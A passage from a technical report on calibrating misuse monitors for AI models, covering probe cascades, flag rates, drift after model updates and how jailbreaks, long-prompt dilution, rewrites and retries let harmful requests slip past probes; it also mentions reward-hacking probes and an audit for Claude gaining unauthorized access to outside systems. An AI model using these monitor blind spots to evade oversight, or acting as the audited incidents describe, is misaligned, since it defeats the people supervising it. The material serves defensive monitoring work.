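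### Choosing which cases to escalate

McKenzie and colleagues escalated the cases nearest the median score. This works when about half the cases are high-stakes, as in their test sets, but it would fail badly where harm is rare. In the invented service, the median exchange is harmless and scores about −8, and the 5% of traffic nearest that score would contain about one harmful exchange every four months.

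Even a good measure of the probe's uncertainty doesn't show whether the second model would do better. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) define the value of escalating a case as the probability that the second model assigns to the correct label minus the probability that the probe assigns to it. The correct label is unknown in live use, so they train another small probe to predict this value from the activations. They then use Learn-then-Test to set a threshold that keeps the number of calls to the second model within a budget, with 90% confidence.

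In two of their examples, the median rule made the wrong decision about escalation. The probe correctly gave a radiology report a 5% chance of being high-stakes, but the rule escalated it to the second model, which wrongly gave it nearly 100%. In the other example, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the probe was wrongly confident that this was low-stakes. The rule therefore didn't escalate the request, although the second model would have corrected the probe's mistake.

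When 35% of cases could be escalated and the second model was strong, their method beat the median rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. When the second model was weaker than the probe, few cases were worth escalating, and replacing the probe's score on any others made the results worse. Half the cases in each of the four datasets were high-stakes, so the size of the gain may be different where harm is rare, but escalation should still depend on how much the second model is likely to help. If the invented service's second model caught only 10% of harmful exchanges in some language, escalating exchanges in that language would be worthwhile only above a probability of 0.06%, eight times the usual threshold.

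### Anthropic's production cascade

Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange too. The final score is a weighted average of the two log-odds:

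z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, so the classifier can clear an exchange that the probe scored high. Unlike Google DeepMind's design, this one has no upper threshold above which the probe's score alone determines the result.

Anthropic ran the system for a month from December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. The system used about an eighth of the computation of an earlier cascade, in which a small language model read everything and escalated about 10%. That small model accounted for about 77% of the earlier cascade's computation. A probe uses almost no computation, and escalating 5.5% instead of 10% nearly halves the remaining 23%, which leaves about 13%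 of the original total.

The final score ranks exchanges but isn't a calibrated log-odds. Because the two weights add up to 1, two scores of 4.6 give a final score of 4.6, as though the classifier had added no information. If two detectors are equally good, their average score should be multiplied by about 1.1 when their scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, and by 2 when their scores are independent within each class. In earlier tests, Cunningham and colleagues used the test set to choose the weights that let through the fewest attacks, which makes those results look slightly too good, though equal weights did almost as well.

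### A flag rate is not a false positive rate

Neither company's paper reports calibrated probabilities. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds that minimized a weighted error, while Cunningham and colleagues set most of theirs to produce a chosen flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues call a classifier "calibrated" when it flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public set of conversations.

A flag rate counts real and false alarms together. If the invented service flags 0.05% of its traffic, it flags 500 exchanges a day. If 60 of them are harmful, the FPR is 0.044% and the precision is 12%. If only ten are harmful, the FPR is 0.049% and the precision is 2%. So when harm is rare, the flag rate is close to the FPR, but the operator can learn almost nothing from it about precision or how much harm the monitor misses. The flag rate can also change when the FPR does not. If the monitor catches 60% of harmful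 exchanges and an attack campaign raises their number from 100 to 1,000 a day, the number of flags rises from 500 to about 1,040.

Flag rates also differ between sources of traffic. An earlier Anthropic classifier, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, flagged 0.038% of production traffic.

### Why the second stage needs its own map

Suppose the invented service's first stage also escalates 5.5% of traffic and has a TPR of 95%. It passes on 55,000 exchanges a day, 95 of them harmful, so the base rate rises from 0.01% to 0.17% and the prior log-odds from −9.21 to −6.36. If the second model is calibrated on balanced data and gives an escalated exchange a score of 4.6, adjusting for the original base rate (4.6 − 9.21) gives a probability of 1%, while adjusting for the base rate among escalated exchanges (4.6 − 6.36) gives 15%.

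Even 15% is probably too high, because it is correct only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Suppose that the second model has a TPR of 90% and would flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, or 1,000 a day, if it read all the traffic. If its false alarms were independent of the probe's, about 55 of the 1,000 would be among the escalated exchanges. Together with about 86 real alarms, that gives a precision of 61%. But security training material is likely to cause false alarms in both stages. If 549 of the 1,000 are among the escalated exchanges, the second model's FPR on those exchanges is 1%, ten times its usual rate, and precision falls to 13%.

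This kind of cascade catches more harmful exchanges when both stages miss the same ones. Of the 100 harmful exchanges, the probe misses five and the second model would miss ten. The cascade catches 90 if the five are among the ten, and 85 if none are.

Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes caught cases of reward hacking that language models reading the agent's written reasoning had missed. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the probe's scores with a language model's improved the results, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. However, these findings mostly concern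 which harmful cases each monitor catches, and the precision of a cascade depends on how much the monitors' false alarms overlap in ordinary traffic. The operator has to measure that overlap on its own escalated exchanges.

### Fitting the second map

The operator should first fix the escalation threshold and then label only exchanges that passed it. In the invented service, the second model flags about 630 of the 55,000 escalated exchanges a day. Labelling all of these and a random 10% of the rest takes about 6,100 labels and finds about one of the second model's misses each day. The operator fits the joint logistic regression described earlier to the probe's score, s₁, and the second model's score, s₂, giving flagged exchanges a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 10. The fitted intercept already includes the −6.36.

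Including s₁ makes the map more accurate, even though every escalated exchange has a high s₁, because an exchange that barely passed the threshold is less likely to be harmful than one far above it. A map based on both scores also stays correct if the operator later raises the escalation threshold, because selecting exchanges by a score that is already in the map doesn't distort it. With s₂ alone, the map's probabilities would then be too low, since the typical exchange with a given s₂ would be more likely to be harmful. The map may not stay correct if the operator lowers the threshold, because this brings in exchanges for which the operator has no labels.

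In a system like Anthropic's, the second model may first read an exchange when the reply is half finished, so the operator should also fit the second map on scores from that point, not on scores for the completed reply. Exchanges that are never escalated keep the probability from the first map.

### Self-assessment

Anthropic also uses a check that does not depend on a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking the model to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model still has its intermediate results for the conversation in memory. The Chinese news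 site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at under 2%.

At an FPR of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both percentages measure agreement with that classifier, not the TPR for actual harm. The comparison leaves out harm that both systems miss and treats harm that only self-assessment catches as a false alarm. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for this task on assessments written by a stronger model, which could make shared mistakes more likely.

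A 1% FPR is also too high to send every flag to a person. At the same rates, the invented service would get about 10,000 false alarms a day and 78 real ones, a precision of 0.8%. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by customer each night and refers accounts with several serious ones to its safety team, rather than using self-assessment to block replies. Grouping can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose an account has ten conversations in a day. If they are all harmless and false alarms are independent, the chance of three or more flags is about 0.011%. If they are all harmful and detections are independent, it is over 99.9%. Three or more flags would then raise the odds of harm by a factor of about 8,800, compared with 78 for one flag on one conversation. The real factor would be lower, because a security trainer's conversations may all trigger false alarms for the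 same reason. Accounts also need their own calibration map, because an account is a different alarm unit from a conversation.

### What the first stage drops

Later stages can't recover a case that never reaches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of old transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the search that assembled those transcripts had left some out.

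Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Anthropic had Claude review. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring but weak evidence that the first stage catches most incidents. If the incidents were independent, a scan that catches 47% of them would have a 5% chance of finding all four.

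Each additional stage that can dismiss cases may dismiss some harmful ones. In the internal monitoring system that OpenAI describes, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow the probes and the model-based reviewer before people respond. If four stages each forwarded 90% of the harmful cases they received, only 66% would reach a person. For 90% to reach a person, each stage would have to forward about 97%.

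## Recalibrating when the traffic or the model changes

A map from scores to probabilities reflects the traffic and the model that produced its calibration set. After the operator fits the map, harm can become more or less common, users can send different kinds of input, and the same score can come to mean something else. Each change needs a different correction, and the wrong one can make the probabilities less accurate.

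### Three changes and their repairs

A change in the base rate alone, which statisticians call label shift, is the easiest to repair. The spread of scores within each class, harmful and harmless, stays the same, so every score keeps its likelihood ratio and only the map's intercept is wrong. The operator fixes the intercept by applying the prior correction again, with the old base rate in place of the training set's. If an attack campaign raises the number of harmful exchanges in the invented service from 100 to 1,000 a day, the correction adds 2.3 to every log-odds. A probability of 1% becomes 9%, and one of 10% becomes 53%.

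Whether the alarm threshold should also move depends on how the operator set it. A threshold set to meet a false-alarm budget can stay where it is, because harmless exchanges score as they did before. If the operator flags everything above a 0.5% probability of harm, the threshold falls from a raw score of 4.9 to 2.0. The monitor then catches 910 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 757, but raises about 10,600 more false alarms a day. That is worthwhile if missing a harmful exchange is 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

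A change in the mix of inputs, known as covariate shift, is harder to correct for. Some kinds of input become more common, but each kind is as likely to be harmful as before. Suppose ten of the invented service's daily exchanges are harmless security training material that scores like attack code. An exchange with a score of 15 then has an 86% probability of harm. If a training company signs up and the ten exchanges become 100, that probability falls to 49%, even though the number of attacks is the same.

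The repair is to refit the map on the old labelled examples with new weights. The weight of each example is

w = (share of its kind in new traffic) / (share of its kind in the calibration set)

If the old calibration set matched the old traffic, each example of training material gets a weight of ten. The operator must be able to recognise the kinds of input but needs no new harm labels. Where the kinds are not obvious, the operator can train a classifier to tell old exchanges from new ones and compute the weights from its odds. A separate calibration map for the training company would be better still, because it would not change the probabilities for other customers.

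Reweighting fails when the old data do not cover the new cases. If the calibration set contains no training material, there are no examples to give a weight of ten. If it contains only two, the refitted map depends heavily on them. In either case, the operator has to label some of the new exchanges.

New labels are also necessary when the same score on the same kind of input starts to correspond to a different probability of harm. This can happen when the operator redefines the event or the developer updates the monitored model. Suppose an update makes the invented service's model refuse more requests for attack code. A probe that reads the request may still give a high score to one the model now refuses, even though the exchange no longer ends in harm. Reweighting the old labels cannot reveal this change because they record outcomes from before the update.

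### Estimating a new base rate without labels

The iterative procedure of Saerens and colleagues is one of two well-known methods for estimating a new base rate from unlabelled traffic. It corrects every probability for the latest estimate of the base rate, averages the results to get the next estimate, and repeats. This is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are hidden. In the attack campaign, the operator would start from the old rate of 0.01%, get successive estimates of about 0.032%, 0.055%, 0.072% and 0.084%, and eventually settle at the true 0.1%. The procedure works this well only because the invented map is exactly right.

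Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced black-box shift estimation in 2018. It needs only the classifier's decisions, so the scores do not have to be calibrated. The operator writes down how often each decision occurs with each true class in the labelled set, then finds the class weights that reproduce the decisions seen in live traffic. At threshold A, with a half-harmful test set, the equations for flagged and unflagged exchanges during the campaign are

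0.45·w₁ + 0.005·w₀ = 0.01089

0.05·w₁ + 0.495·w₀ = 0.98911

The solution is w₁ = 0.002 for harmful exchanges and w₀ = 1.998 for harmless ones. Half the test set is harmful, so the new base rate is 0.5 × 0.002, or 0.1%. With more equations, the method can also estimate the rates of several kinds of harm at once. With two classes, it gives the same answer as the earlier flag-rate formula and is just as sensitive to small errors in the FPR.

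Both methods assume that only the base rate has changed, and unlabelled data cannot confirm this. Suppose the invented service starts without any training material, then gets 100 extra exchanges a day whose scores have the same spread as those of attack code. The table gives three possible explanations.

| What happened | Change | Harmful exchanges a day | Probability of harm at a score of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
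| Attackers doubled their activity | Base rate | 200 | 97% |
| A security training company signed up | Mix of inputs | 100 | 49% |
| Requests for attack code doubled, but an updated model refuses 90% of them | Meaning of the score | 20 | 10% |

The distribution of scores is identical in all three cases, so both methods would report 200 harmful exchanges in each. Reviewers could tell the cases apart by labeling just 20 exchanges with scores near 15, of which about 19, ten or two would be harmful, depending on the case.

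If only the base rate of harmful exchanges has changed (label shift), the new distribution of scores must be a mixture of the old distributions for harmful and harmless exchanges. Unlabelled scores can sometimes show that it isn't, which means something else has changed.

### Longer prompts and unfamiliar tasks

A change in prompt length alone can break a monitor. Besides the linear probes described earlier, Kramár and colleagues tested an attention probe, which averages token scores with learned weights. They trained it and set its threshold on short prompts only. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, most of which consisted of harmless code.

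Dilution probably explains much of this. Suppose the probe gives each token of a 50-token attack 1,000 times the weight of any other token. The attack gets 98% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 5% in a prompt of 900,000. A version of the probe that uses the highest weighted average in any ten-token window avoids this dilution. It missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of long ones.

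Other designs had the opposite problem and flagged too many harmless prompts. One that adds up the highest scores from 20 sets of weights caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, while the attention probe flagged none. The right correction for long prompts therefore depends on the design, since the attention probe would need a lower threshold and the other a higher one. Reweighting could not have produced either correction, because the validation data contained no long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

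The change can also be much less obvious. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the agent, the type of attack and the monitor stayed the same, and only the users' tasks were new. The threshold for the 10% budget was the fifth-highest score among 100 safe calibration cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution, about four of the 75 with a safe attempt would have raised a false alarm, but 14 did (18.7%). Gao calculated that 14 or more would occur by chance 0.17% of the time, even allowing for luck in the choice of the threshold.

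At the stricter threshold for the 5% budget, the same monitor had no false alarms. All 14 cases therefore scored between the fifth-highest and the second-highest calibration score, so a check at one threshold is weak evidence about performance at another.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, uses the term "calibration transfer" for whether a threshold keeps its false positive rate on new harmless traffic. It warns that curated instruction datasets can differ substantially from what real users write. The best threshold can also change with writing style. For one of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested on medical statements, it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00.

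### Repairing a probe that moved to new videos

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, measured how much a shift worsens calibration and how much several fixes help. Their probes use the activations of video question-answering models to predict whether the footage so far contains the evidence for an answer. On three evaluations with familiar data, the probes' ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14. When they applied a probe unchanged to a different benchmark, its ECE was 0.81.

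The probe's ranking transferred to the new benchmark much better than its cut-off did. Its AUROC there was 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on that benchmark. But with the original cut-off, it classified 99.3% of the video windows as "ready" when only 13% were. Ben-Ami and colleagues then kept the probe's weights and used eight labelled videos to choose a new cut-off.

| Method | Accuracy |
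|---|---|
| Original threshold | 13.8% |
| New threshold that maximises TPR minus FPR | 69.6% |
| New intercept | 86.5% |
| Best possible threshold | 86.8% |
| Always answering "not ready" | 86.9% |

The new intercept repaired nearly all the damage, but the probe's predictions were still no more accurate than predictions that ignored the video. Because 87% of windows were not ready, always predicting "not ready" would give high accuracy. The probe was still useful for ranking windows.

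Ben-Ami and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference in base rates. In seven test sets with unequal classes, eight labelled videos closed an average of 93% of the gap to the best threshold. Five balanced sets had almost no gap, and using eight labelled videos made accuracy slightly worse.

However, the change in base rate cannot fully explain the failure on the new benchmark. About 69% of windows in the training data were ready, so a fall to 13% should have lowered the probe's average output, but that average was 94%. Correcting for the two base rates subtracts 2.7 from the log-odds, which turns 94% into 51%, still far too high. The scores themselves must also have risen. A formula based on the base rates misses this rise, but an intercept fitted on labels corrects both errors.

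Methods without labels were unlikely to work here. Black-box shift estimation starts from the share of cases above the threshold, which provides almost no information when nearly every case is above it. Temperature scaling can't move any score across a threshold of 50%.

### Refusing to set a threshold

Operators can at least avoid claiming more for a monitor than its calibration data support. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict when a robot would fail its task. They used Learn-then-Test to jointly certify a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures detected in time. For most of the targets they tried, the method could not certify any threshold in four to seven of 14 runs.

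When Learn-then-Test certified a threshold, both targets held in every run on new episodes of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of the certified runs, depending on the target. A simpler method that always returns a threshold met the false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison somewhat favours Learn-then-Test, because its figures leave out the runs where its targets were hardest to meet and it certified no threshold.

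The method uses calibration data from familiar tasks to decide whether to certify a threshold. It can therefore detect that a probe is too weak or the sample too small, but it has no data on tasks that arrive later. Podolinsky and colleagues say their guarantees do not formally cover unfamiliar tasks.

### When the developer updates the monitored model

A probe reads one model's activations, so updating that model can break the probe even if users behave as before. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained linear probes for four properties (harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and whether the model should comply or refuse) at six layers, with five versions of each. Duan then kept the probes fixed while applying up to 12 kinds of update to the models, for a total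 of 2,520 combinations of probe and update.

Some of the updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it takes fewer resources to run. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

| Update | Combinations with a large drop | Combinations with an AUROC below 0.70 |
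|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.8% to 3.3%, depending on the type | None of 840 |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and Duan suggests that this also leaves the activations nearly unchanged. The damage to probes also depended on the property they detect. Probes for personal information had a large drop in performance in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for probes for compliance or refusal.

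The information usually survived in the activations: in 42 combinations that Duan checked, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. An easier repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that converts each new activation x′ into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then scores A·x′. Of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired all 111.

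Duan counted a repair as successful if the probe regained half the lost AUROC or reached 0.70. This standard is lenient, and it measures only ranking. Realignment is impossible unless the developer records the old model's activations before retiring it.

### A stable AUROC can hide a broken threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the model with a later public version and measured the false positive rate again. Nine of the comparisons were mostly between a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained to follow instructions. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of these. In nine other comparisons, which involved later updates to instruction-following models, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups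 also differed in their data and prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.006. At threshold A, the invented service would go from 10,000 false alarms a day to 151,000. The opposite failure is easier to overlook because the monitor raises fewer alarms. After one update of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the FPR fell by about 95% and the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.97 or above. None of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

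The update mostly shifted and stretched the scores of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim predicted the new FPR by shifting and rescaling the old scores to match the mean and standard deviation measured after the update. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate in 57 of 63 comparisons, compared with 46 when they matched only the mean. If harmful scores shift and stretch in the same way, refitting the slope and intercept would also be enough to repair the probability map, but the prediction used only harmless prompts.

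Resetting the threshold worked well. In all nine comparisons in the first group, Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. The average FPR on other harmless prompts was then between 0.98% and 1.02%. The stored prompts have to resemble live traffic. Shire and Kim cite a similar study in which resetting the threshold worked only with prompts from the population used to validate the original threshold.

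Realignment didn't reliably restore the threshold. With one common way of fitting the matrix, the FPR was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another it was off by that much in 13. This is compatible with Duan's result, because a probe can rank prompts well again while all its scores are still somewhat too high. An operator that realigns its probe should also set the threshold again and refit the map.

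Keeping the flag rate constant needs only live traffic, but it can make the monitor miss most harmful prompts when they become more common. Shire and Kim tested a version of this on traffic in which the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update. The extra attacks raised the threshold, and the monitor caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

Stored prompts keep their labels only if the event depends on the prompt alone, as it did in both studies. In the invented service, the event is the model supplying attack code, so the updated model has to answer the stored prompts again. Ordinary harmless prompts will almost always keep their labels, but reviewers need to relabel the requests for attack code, because the new model may refuse some that the old one answered.

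### Checks for drift

Shire and Kim also compared ways to notice a broken threshold without new labels. Their own check uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the stored harmless prompts' scores before the update (0) and after it (1). It treats the scores as a bell curve and estimates how much the FPR at threshold T has changed:

G = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the invented service, harmless scores have a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4.47, and an FPR of 0.05% corresponds to a threshold of 6.7. If an update raises the mean to −7 and the standard deviation to 4.7, G is 3.5. A fairly small change in typical scores has more than tripled the false alarms.

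The table gives the results for 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. "Broken" means that the FPR at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Broken thresholds detected | Sound thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, by Duan's criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated change in FPR (G) | 92% | 90% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

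The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises many false warnings because it reacts to changes anywhere in the distribution, including ones far below the threshold. Comparing the activations of the old and new models directly was also unreliable. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure stayed above 0.99 at every layer, even though the false positive rate had roughly tripled.

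Counting is simpler than estimating G and did about as well at an FPR of 1%. At the invented service's FPR of 0.05%, 1,000 prompts would be too few for counting, because only one prompt in 2,000 scores above the threshold. G uses every score, but at such a low rate it depends on the tail of the bell curve. The operator can use G as a warning but should set the new threshold from observed scores.

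### Cisco's fixed scale for false positives

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes how the security company Cisco keeps thresholds stable when it releases a new detector. The method gives up on probabilities. It converts each raw score into a calibrated score that stands for a fixed FPR:

| Calibrated score | Harmless cases at or above it |
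|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |

With each release, engineers sort the new detector's scores on harmless cases and fit a new conversion. A customer who blocks at 0.50 can keep that setting, which should still block about one harmless request in 1,000. Cisco argues that a probability would be a worse basis because it depends on how often attackers strike and what they try, both of which change quickly. Harmless traffic is plentiful and changes more slowly.

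To estimate an FPR of p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence, Berlin's rule of thumb requires

n ≈ 4/(r²·p)

harmless cases. An FPR of 0.1% takes 16,000 cases for a precision of ±50% and 64,000 for ±25%. At the invented service's 0.05%, both numbers double.

Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud. On transactions not used in the fit, the FPR's relative error was at most 2.3% at every target from 10% down to 0.1%. At 0.01% the error was 7%, but that figure is based on only 13 transactions. The test used one detector and split a single dataset, so it shows that the conversion is accurate when neither the traffic nor the detector changes. Cisco says that operators still need fresh harmless data and drift monitoring.

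People may read a score of 0.50 on Cisco's scale as a 50% chance of harm, but in the invented service, 6% of alarms at that threshold would be real. As with certified thresholds, reviewers also have to remove any attacks from the highest-scoring cases before the fit. An operator can use Cisco's scale to set thresholds and fit a separate map for the probabilities it shows to reviewers.

### A procedure for recalibration

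The operator should keep a fixed set of harmless and harmful prompts and run it through every new version of the model before release. Because the prompts don't change, any change in their scores comes from the model. Changes that appear only in live traffic come from the users. The set should include every important language, product and prompt length. The operator also has to protect the set from tampering, since an attacker who can add prompts to it can move the threshold.

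If the FPR on harmless prompts has changed, the operator resets the threshold using those prompts' new scores, then checks how many harmful prompts the monitor catches at that threshold. With 100 stored harmful prompts and a usual detection rate of 61%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a fall to 45% would be strong evidence that the ranking has become worse. The operator would then try realignment, and retrain if detection is still poor.

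In live traffic, the most useful check compares the number of harmful exchanges that reviewers confirm with the sum of the probabilities that the map gave to all the exchanges they read. Suppose reviewers in the invented service read every exchange with a score above 7.6. On a normal day they read 300 exchanges, the probabilities add up to 54, and they usually confirm between 43 and 65 as harmful. If the number of harmful exchanges doubles, they read about 354. The old map's probabilities add up to 78, but the reviewers confirm 108, a difference of almost five standard deviations.

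The operator can then compare predicted and observed rates of harm in separate score bands. A change in the base rate shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every band. In the tenfold campaign, exchanges predicted at 1% turn out harmful 9% of the time, and those predicted at 30% turn out harmful 81% of the time. An influx of 100 training exchanges instead leaves the 1% band almost unchanged and cuts the rate at a score of 15 from 94% to 49%. Comparing groups of customers separately would show where the influx came from.

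| Finding | Repair | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| The FPR on stored harmless prompts has changed | New threshold | None for harmless prompts that stay harmless; at least 5,990 such prompts to certify an FPR of 0.05% |
| The gap in log-odds is the same in every score band | New intercept | About 300 high-scoring exchanges, around 50 of them harmful |
| The gap differs between score bands | New slope and intercept | About 100 harmful exchanges across the range of scores, plus harmless ones |
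| The gap differs between groups or kinds of input | New weights, or a map for each group | None for new weights if old labels cover every kind; otherwise at least 20 harmful exchanges per group |
| The probe ranks stored prompts worse | Realignment, then retraining if necessary, then a new threshold and map | None for realignment; roughly 600 to 3,200 for retraining, plus a calibration set |

The 300 exchanges in the second row are one day's reviews in the invented service. If the slope is fixed, they determine the new odds to within a factor of about 1.4, with 95% confidence. To fit a new slope, the operator could label every exchange with a probability above 0.1%, about 7,600 a day, including 87 harmful ones. The range for retraining comes from the two studies of model updates, in which Duan trained each probe on about 600 examples and Shire and Kim used 3,200.

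Attacks that the probe has stopped recognising get low scores, so reviewing only high-scoring exchanges will miss them. The operator should keep labelling a random sample of unflagged traffic, and enlarge the sample after any update or when a new kind of customer arrives. Until there are enough labels to recalibrate, the operator can give reviewers the old probability, with a note that it predates the change, and set the threshold using only the scores of harmless exchanges.

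## Whether calibration survives adversarial inputs

The repairs in the previous section assume that traffic changes for reasons unrelated to the monitor, but attackers change their inputs in response to it. A calibrated probability describes a population of exchanges, and attackers choose which harmful exchanges enter that population. Harmless users mostly don't care how the probe scores them, so their scores should change little from day to day.

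Under attack, the FPR is more trustworthy than the TPR. As Shire and Kim point out, the FPR depends only on harmless scores, so a threshold fitted on harmless traffic can keep its FPR however attackers change their harmful requests. The TPR depends on text that attackers write, and so does every number calculated from it, including precision and the probability of harm at a given score. Gao notes that the 59 harmless units needed to certify a 5% FPR budget don't measure the TPR, and that the certificates don't cover adversaries.

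### Evidence for the asymmetry

*Beyond AUROC* tested detectors on twelve families of published jailbreaks, including SAA, with thresholds set on real users' harmless prompts. The table shows the results for a linear probe on four open models at a target FPR of 1%.

| Model | FPR on new harmless prompts | Average TPR over twelve families | TPR on SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1.2% | 36% | 0% |
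| Llama-3 | 0.4% | 42% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 29% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 1.2% | 19% | 0% |

Each FPR was measured on 500 prompts, so all four are consistent with the 1% target. The TPR was far less predictable, even though nobody had adapted these jailbreaks to the detectors. A high TPR on one family of jailbreaks also did not predict a high TPR on another. MTK is a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples. With a target FPR of 5% on Llama-3, it caught 96% of one family and 0.2% of another.

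Prompts from the same jailbreak family can have very similar scores, so a threshold may catch nearly all of them or almost none. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. If a jailbreak that scores below the threshold becomes popular, a monitor's true positive rate could fall sharply within days.

The false positive rate (FPR) held only because the thresholds came from real users' prompts. When the threshold for a 5% FPR came from a curated set of instructions instead, the linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of real users' harmless prompts.

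### Attacks do not all lower the score

Kramár and colleagues measured how often their monitors missed plain short attacks, the same attacks combined with known jailbreaks, and versions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten.

| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
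| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The jailbreaks made attacks easier for the selected probe to catch, but much harder for the linear probe that averages over tokens. The two linear probes differ only in how they combine token scores, so the text that jailbreaks add probably dilutes the average. An operator can't correct for attacks by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the right correction depends on the probe and the attack, and can even have the opposite sign.

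The 42.5% is not a worst case, because Gemini rewrote each attack only once, without feedback on whether the result got past the probe. An earlier version of the test used feedback and was not significantly better, but a determined person might make better use of it. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

Attackers can also retry. If each attempt has an independent 42% chance of escaping the probe, three attempts have an 80% chance of at least one escape and a 93% chance of at least one flag. Investigating flagged accounts is therefore much more likely to work against a persistent attacker than only blocking individual replies.

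### The effect on the invented service

At threshold A, the invented service's probe misses 10% of harmful exchanges. Suppose attackers start rewriting their requests and the miss rate rises to 42%. True alarms fall from 90 to 58 a day, while false alarms stay at 9,999. Precision falls from 0.9% to 0.6%, which is a small change because almost all the alarms were already false. The chance that an unflagged exchange is harmful rises from 1 in 99,000 to 1 in 24,000.

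The operator would not notice this from the number of alarms. The total falls by 32, from 10,089 to 10,057, and false alarms alone typically vary by about 100 from day to day.

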